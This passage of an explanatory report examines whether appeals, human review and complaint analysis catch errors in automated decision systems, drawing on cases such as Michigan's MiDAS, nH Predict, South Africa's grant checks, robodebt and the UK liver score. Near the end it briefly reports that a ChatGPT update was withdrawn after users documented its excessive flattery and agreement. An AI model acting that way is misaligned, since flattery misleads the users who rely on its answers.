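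naviHealth also has a model called nH Predict, which uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay in a nursing facility and what help they will need afterwards. It is tempting to read the 97% as the model's error rate. A group of patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth over the allegation that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. But in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company states that only physicians deny care, that they do not rely on the tool, and that staff stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023. If that is true, it played no part in the denials of June 2024.

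The tool may matter more for patients who are already in a nursing facility. UnitedHealth Group says that its care coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay is still necessary. At the review, a coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a physician, who can end coverage. A forecast of a short stay could therefore expose a patient to a possible denial sooner, even if the physician never sees the forecast.

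The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not decided who is right, and its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions for later in the case. The order cites the Senate's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at once, the increase does not show which was responsible. The court had still not decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action when it reset the deadlines in its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* in May 2026.

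### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan did what Medicare's figures lack and went back over its decisions whether or not anyone had appealed. From 2013 to 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to accuse people of benefit fraud. It was not a statistical model. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes a chain of fixed rules:

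1. The software searched claimants' records for discrepancies and flagged them.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. It used logic trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules, to decide whether there was fraud.
4. It began collecting the money, including by taking tax refunds and part of people's wages.

Some of the rules were crude. The software treated claimants as guilty of fraud if they did not return the questionnaire or if they ticked certain multiple-choice answers, as the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains.

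Another mistake came from averaging wages. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks. If the agency spreads her pay evenly over the quarter, she seems to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) links averaged wages to 72% of the reversals in one large batch of cases.

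People accused of fraud could appeal, but many did not find out in time. The state auditor concluded that in 2014 the agency had failed to give them proper notice, which kept them from meeting the deadline, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Among those who did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of cases. The state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions, as Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* (2024) reports.

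Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and then reviewed its earlier ones. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the final results.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
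| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS comes from the first batch of cases. In Michigan, the success rate on appeal (92%) was higher than the true rate of reversals, but not far higher. MiDAS is only one system, and its error rate was unusually high, so the same may not hold for Medicare.

In the second row of the table, 44% of the findings were wrong even though an investigator had worked on every case. The computer alone did worse, with 85% wrong, but the investigators may have had different kinds of case, so the difference between the two rates is not a measure of how much they helped.

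Compensation took much longer than the review. In 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit by making its new practices binding, and it began to refund $20.8 million. Claimants also wanted damages for the harm they had suffered in the meantime, which the state resisted until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022. In January 2024, nearly nine years after the claimants had sued, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, describes claimants who had lost homes and cars or gone bankrupt, and some who were still failing credit checks.

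### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's system had almost the opposite appeal record. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people with virtually no income. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency automatically checked their income against government databases and bank accounts. May (2026) reports in *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system* that commercial banks did the account checks under contract.

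This was also a set of fixed rules. Legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that one test for income was whether an applicant had received any bank deposit. A short-term loan, or money held for a neighbour, could therefore count as income. Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) argue in *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* that without human review, such checks give a wrong picture of how people in informal work get by.

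About 16 million people received the grant at first, and 5.6 million in 2022. The fall does not show how many refusals were wrong, because the eligibility rules had also changed.

Refused applicants could appeal only online. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in 2023. They say that the databases wrongly exclude people 33% of the time and that 99% of appeals fail (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). These are one side's figures, but if a third of refusals were wrong and the people who appealed were typical of those refused, about 33 in every 100 appeals should have succeeded instead of one.

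A 99% rejection rate for appeals is convincing evidence that a government's first decisions are nearly always right only if the appeals could have changed those decisions. If an appeal applies the same rule to the same bank account, a loan that was wrongly counted as income the first time will be counted as income again.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal. At the hearing on August 25, 2026, the National Treasury warned that widening the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The judges asked whether people too poor to own a phone should have to apply online, and reserved judgment.

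### Do reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

Human review can increase the number of wrong decisions as well as reduce it. Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 people, 30 of them wrongly, and a loan officer reviews every refusal. An officer who spots 60% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly reverses 10% of the correct ones fixes 18 errors and makes seven new ones. An officer who mostly defers to the score, spotting only 20% of the wrong refusals but still reversing 10% of the correct ones, fixes six errors and makes seven new ones.

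The balance also depends on how often the model is wrong. If only five of the 100 refusals were wrong, even the better officer would correct three and make about ten new errors. Appeals help here because they direct the officer to doubtful cases. If four of the five wrongly refused people appeal, along with six of the others, the same officer corrects two or three errors and makes fewer than one new error on average. But the fifth wrongly refused person gets no review.

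Ben Green, the best-known critic of human oversight, examined 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that requiring oversight can legitimize a faulty system and let its vendor and the agency escape blame. Green would require agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system.

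Later experiments partly support this. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially if they saw it before forming their own view. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI did better.

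Defenders of human review usually argue that it works if the reviewer has independent evidence and time to consider it. The first condition has good support. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had made some families' risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, they had other information about the family, including what the caller had told them.

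*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from a trial in an American court, which compared the bail decisions a judge made with and without seeing a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the decisions more accurate, but decisions based on the score alone would have been less accurate than those of the judge, who could consider the rest of the case.

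The Michigan and Medicare cases also fit this pattern, though less clearly. Medicare patients often win appeals after their doctor sends more evidence, and in Michigan neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the fraud findings when lawyers asked for it. Colorado's requirement that a reviewer consider the primary evidence therefore has better support than a requirement that a human merely be involved.

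Having someone outside the organisation check the reviewer may also help. The inspector general has suggested that automatic independent review makes Medicare Advantage insurers take a first appeal more seriously. That would help explain why appeals succeed more often there than in Medicaid plans or the marketplaces, neither of which has automatic outside review. But the three markets differ in many other ways, and KFF found that UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid without such review.

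The evidence on time is weaker because none of these studies isolates the effect of giving a reviewer longer, though it seems obvious that an officer with five minutes per file will check less than one with an hour.

### Does the chance to appeal make a decision seem fairer?

Lawmakers sometimes defend appeals by arguing that people accept a bad result more readily after a hearing. Abiri (2026) makes the same argument about AI in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, drawing on research into how people respond to courts and police. On this view, an accurate system can still lose public acceptance if it offers no credible review of its decisions.

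Experiments with automated decisions have had mixed results. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between different kinds of review. Participants preferred a quick human review in which they could take part, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. The results don't show how people feel after going through a review.

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested whether appeals improve people's views of content moderation in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*. Participants considered a decision to take down social media content, and were given one of several ways to appeal or none. None of the appeals made the decision seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. Many participants used the appeal to object to the whole system, including its aims and its use of automation. Losing a social media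 account matters less than losing a benefit, so the result may not apply to people with much more at stake. But a deployer should not assume that adding an appeal form will make people trust its model.

### Delay, and harm before the hearing

Even a successful appeal can come too late. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average. The patient may have to stay in hospital during that time, and many Medicare Advantage plans charge members for each day there.

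Winning an appeal may not protect a resident for long either. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) quotes the board chair of a nursing-home association who had to help residents "appeal to continue their stays up to 12 times — winning every time". Each decision covered only a limited period, so another denial could soon follow.

In Michigan, the worst harm came from collecting money before hearing appeals. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped automatic fraud decisions by 2015, but this problem continued. In 2025 the agency agreed to a $55 million settlement over claims that it had wrongly asked more than 23,000 workers to repay pandemic benefits before dealing with their protests or appeals, according to its *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025).

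An agency can prevent this by continuing to pay until it has decided the appeal, but that has a cost too. Suppose it accuses 1,000 people of fraud, each receives $300 a week, and all of them appeal and wait 20 weeks for a decision. Each person's payments over that time total $6,000.

| Share of accusations that are wrong | Withheld from entitled people if payments stop | Paid to people not entitled if payments continue |
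|---|---|---|
| 70%, as in Michigan | $4.2 million | $1.8 million |
| 10% | $0.6 million | $5.4 million |

The totals are not enough to decide the matter, because a family that misses 20 weeks of income may lose its home, while the agency can try to recover an overpayment. The agency also can't fill in the table unless it knows how many of its accusations are wrong, and it can't work that out from its appeal figures alone.

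## Can complaints reveal faults that monitoring misses?

Complaints can reveal some faults that monitoring misses, because they come from people whose outcomes the deployer would otherwise never learn and can concern things the deployer does not measure. Complaints are a poor guide to how common a fault is, since many wronged people never complain. Researchers have worked out how to test complaints for patterns, but there is little evidence that deployers of predictive models do so.

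### What an upheld appeal adds

A monitor that relies on repayments cannot detect the car lender's wrong refusals. If the woman proves that the debt is not hers and the lender reverses its decision, the lender learns about one of these errors. How much a successful complaint reveals depends on the kind of decision. A benefits agency that upholds an appeal against a fraud finding learns the true outcome, which is that the claim was honest. The lender learns only that it used wrong data, and has to wait to see whether the woman repays.

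The lender should also be careful about retraining on such cases. Suppose it upholds 20 appeals from people with false debts in their files, and all 20 repay their loans. If it adds these cases to the training data without removing the false debts, the model may learn that large debts are harmless. The lender has to correct the inputs first, and even then people who appeal are not typical of everyone it refuses.

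Upheld appeals are more useful for finding other people with the same problem. The lender could search its refused applications for debts recorded under a different name or address. It could also use the woman's file as a stress test that every later version of the model has to pass.

### From single complaints to a pattern

A cluster of complaints can reveal a group that nobody thought to test. Suppose the lender decides 2,000 applications and gets 100 complaints, and a clerk notices that many of the complaints come from people who recently moved to the country.

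| | Recent arrivals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 400 (20%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Complaints | 30 (30%) | 70 (70%) |
| Complaints per 100 decisions | 7.5 | 4.4 |

If recent arrivals and others are equally likely to complain about a wrong decision, recent arrivals get wrong decisions at 7.5/4.4 = 1.7 times the rate of others. If recent arrivals are half as likely to complain, each of their complaints represents twice as many wrong decisions, and the ratio is 3.4. If they are twice as likely to complain, the ratio is below 0.9, so they get wrong decisions slightly less often than others.

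Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turn this comparison into a sequential test that the deployer can update after every complaint. One version uses the same gambling idea as the monitors for known outcomes:

1. Define the groups, such as every combination of age band and sex, and find each group's share of all decisions.
2. Choose β, the degree of over-representation that matters. With β = 1.2, a group with 20% of decisions must account for more than 24% of complaints.
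3. Give each group a gambler with $1, who bets that the group is over-represented. After each complaint, multiply the money by 1 + λ × (x − β × share), where x is 1 if the complaint came from the group and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the bet.
4. Flag a group when its gambler's money reaches the number of groups divided by the permitted chance of a false alarm. With 29 groups and a 10% chance, that is $290.

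If the lender watches only recent arrivals, with β = 1 and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the gambler needs about 105 complaints at best.

The limit on false alarms applies only to a group's share of complaints, so the deployer has to assume something about who complains to draw a conclusion about wrong decisions. If a flagged group files at most b times as many complaints per wrong decision as the average, its rate of wrong decisions is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the rate is at least 1.4 times the average. The average includes the group, so recent arrivals would have a ratio of 30/20 = 1.5 instead of 1.7.

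Unfounded complaints count towards b as well. A group that the lender correctly refuses more often may complain more for that reason alone.

With stronger assumptions, the deployer can estimate the rate of wrong decisions. Suppose 7.5% of recent arrivals complain, and the lender believes that complaints come from 10% of the people it decides wrongly about and 5% of the rest. If so, half of its decisions about recent arrivals are wrong. But if 20% of the people it decides wrongly about complain, only one decision in six is wrong. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how often wronged people complain, which the lender cannot learn from the complaints alone.

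### Vaccine reports and simulated mortgage complaints

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). They took reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after Covid-19 vaccination, replayed them in the order they arrived, and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the gambler's test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. With β = 3, it flagged the young men after 80 reports, on April 5. Researchers later confirmed the pattern, so the test might have saved time. But the team already knew which side effect to look for, and at the time somebody would have had to identify myocarditis as the one to test.

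The second experiment is closer to the car loan. It used real 2019 decisions on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three of the largest American lenders, with 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio, though a lender can have other good reasons to refuse. Nobody had collected complaints, so the team simulated them in three ways. The table gives averages over 100 runs of the gambler's test. "Harm" is the rate of such refusals in the first group flagged, relative to the average.

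| Who complains most readily | Complaints needed, β = 1.2 | Harm | Complaints needed, β = 1.8 | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused people equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Refused people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

On average, the flagged groups had more harmful refusals, even when most of the people complaining had not been harmed. But the guarantee did not ensure this. In the last scenario, one group filed 2.7 times as many complaints per harmful refusal as the average. To be sure that a flagged group's rate of harmful refusals was at least 20% above average, the team would have needed β = 1.2 × 2.7 = 3.2. In the same scenario, a faster version of the test, with only an approximate limit on false alarms, used β = 1.6 and flagged groups whose rate was on average only 1.05 times the overall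 rate.

At 100 complaints a year, the car lender would need four to six years to collect the 403 to 638 complaints in the first column. The method therefore suits a regulator, a credit bureau or a large vendor, which can pool complaints about the same system from many places.

### A fault that accurate predictions can hide

Monitoring compares predictions with outcomes, so it cannot show that a model predicts the wrong thing. For example, since 2018 the UK's system for allocating livers has ranked patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score is the difference between a patient's predicted survival with a transplant and without one, but it counts only survival over the next five years.

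Suppose a 30-year-old would live for four of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for two without one and 4.5 with one. The older patient gains 2.5 years and the younger one half a year, so the liver goes to the older patient, even if over a lifetime the transplant would give the younger patient 30 more years and the older one ten. All four five-year predictions could be correct, and monitoring them would reveal no fault.

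Narayanan, Wang and colleagues recount in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that a patient group pointed out the problem in 2015. The health service launched the score anyway, and kept the five-year limit when it revised the model in 2022. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, later discovered the effect through a web calculator and found there was no appeals process. A study in *The Lancet* confirmed the bias in 2024. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

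NHS Blood and Transplant defends the system by saying that it saves lives, and Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies support this. The dispute is partly about what the system should achieve, which no error rate can settle. PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) calls for peer review of the score and for the monitoring committee to continue, with patients and the public involved.

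### Silence and campaigns

The people a system serves worst may also complain least. A group that receives 20% of decisions and makes 10% of complaints appears to do well. But if its members are only a fifth as likely as others to complain about a wrong decision, their rate of wrong decisions is 2.2 times as high, and the test would never flag them. Some people do not know there is anything to complain about. Meredith, for example, learned only by accident that the liver score existed.

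The deployer can estimate how often wrongly refused people complain by reviewing a random sample of refusals from each group, whether or not anyone complained. If it finds 40 wrong refusals in one group's sample and four of those people had complained, about one in ten wrongly refused people in that group complains. It can then adjust for each group's rate when comparing complaints between groups.

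Organised complaints distort the figures in the other direction. Suppose a group receives 20% of decisions and files 20 of 100 complaints. If a campaign adds 25 more from that group, it has 45 of 125, or 36%, and its apparent rate of wrong decisions is 2.25 times that of others. The simplest form of the test also assumes that complaints are independent, which is untrue of a campaign.

But an organised campaign's complaints can be valid, and the Uber fine followed an organised complaint. A deployer that suspects a campaign should investigate a random sample of its complaints instead of discarding them all. It could also count only upheld complaints, but then the result depends on how good the reviews are.

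### Appeals settled one at a time

An organisation can lose repeated appeals without changing the system that caused them. Australia's "robodebt" scheme used a fixed rule, much like Michigan's, to send debt notices automatically based on averaged income. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

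In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled against the department in individual cases. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes a royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging incomes. The department did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. The manager of the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read a key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year (about 33 per person).

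In an unnamed Dutch city, caseworkers use a rule-based tool called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* that complaints go back to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city's own assessment gave no error rate for the tool because the city considered errors too marginal to quantify. De Troya and colleagues warn that the developer may therefore never learn of a systematic fault. Their study had only eight participants and did not show that such a fault exists, but the city could not easily rule one out.

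### Linking a complaint to the model

To learn from a complaint, the deployer must be able to reconstruct the decision. It therefore needs records of every case, because it cannot know in advance who will complain.

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Model version and threshold | Running the model that made the decision |
| Inputs as the model received them, with source and date | Finding wrong or outdated data |
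| Score, decision and any change by staff | Separating the model's errors from those of staff |
| The person's group, where the deployer may record it | Comparing shares of complaints and decisions |
| Result of the complaint, corrected inputs and cause | Finding the same fault in other cases |

In the woman's case, the lender would first run the old version on the original inputs. If the score is not 12%, the records are incomplete or the software has changed. The lender would then remove the debt and run the model again. A score of 6% would show that the data caused the refusal. The source field would show which bureau supplied the debt and which other applicants might have the same problem.

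The version number matters because complaints arrive late. If the lender switches to a new version on July 1, many of July's complaints will be about decisions that the old version made in June. A lender that counted complaints by date of arrival could wrongly blame the new version and withdraw it. In the Dutch city, staff from civil society groups could not tell from the public register whether the risk assessments of Avola applied to the version in use.

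### Who uses complaints this way

In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) could find no public reporting systems in mainstream use that combine individual complaints to evaluate an AI system. They contrast VAERS, where officials look for unusual numbers of reports about a vaccine, with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's complaint database. The bureau passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found worrying trends in that database, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from such patterns.

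Complaints can bring quick results when a fault affects nearly everyone. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began posting examples of its excessive flattery and agreement. People who are refused loans are less likely to discover that they have a problem in common.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *DISP 1.3 Complaints handling rules* place a general duty on British financial firms to take reasonable steps to identify and fix recurring problems, for example by analysing the causes of individual complaints. Under the accompanying guidance, a firm that finds such a problem should consider compensating customers who never complained.

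The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024) reviewed 40 firms and found that most had a procedure for finding causes. However, some had data too coarse to compare groups of customers, and it was not always evident that firms acted on the harm they found. The review was not about models, but its example shows how an inquiry can overlook one. Five successive "why" questions about a refused loan lead to the conclusion that the lender had not tested its marketing materials, but none of them addresses whether the applicant's credit score was right.

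The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets more specific requirements for the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, after a case about its use of facial recognition. It bans the company from using that technology in its shops for five years and sets conditions for any other biometric surveillance. Rite Aid must investigate every complaint to determine whether the system's output was wrong and what contributed to the error. Each month it must remove from its database any sample linked to two or more wrong outputs, including those found through complaints. It must stop using the system if complaints and tests give it reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm, and changes do not promptly remove the risk.
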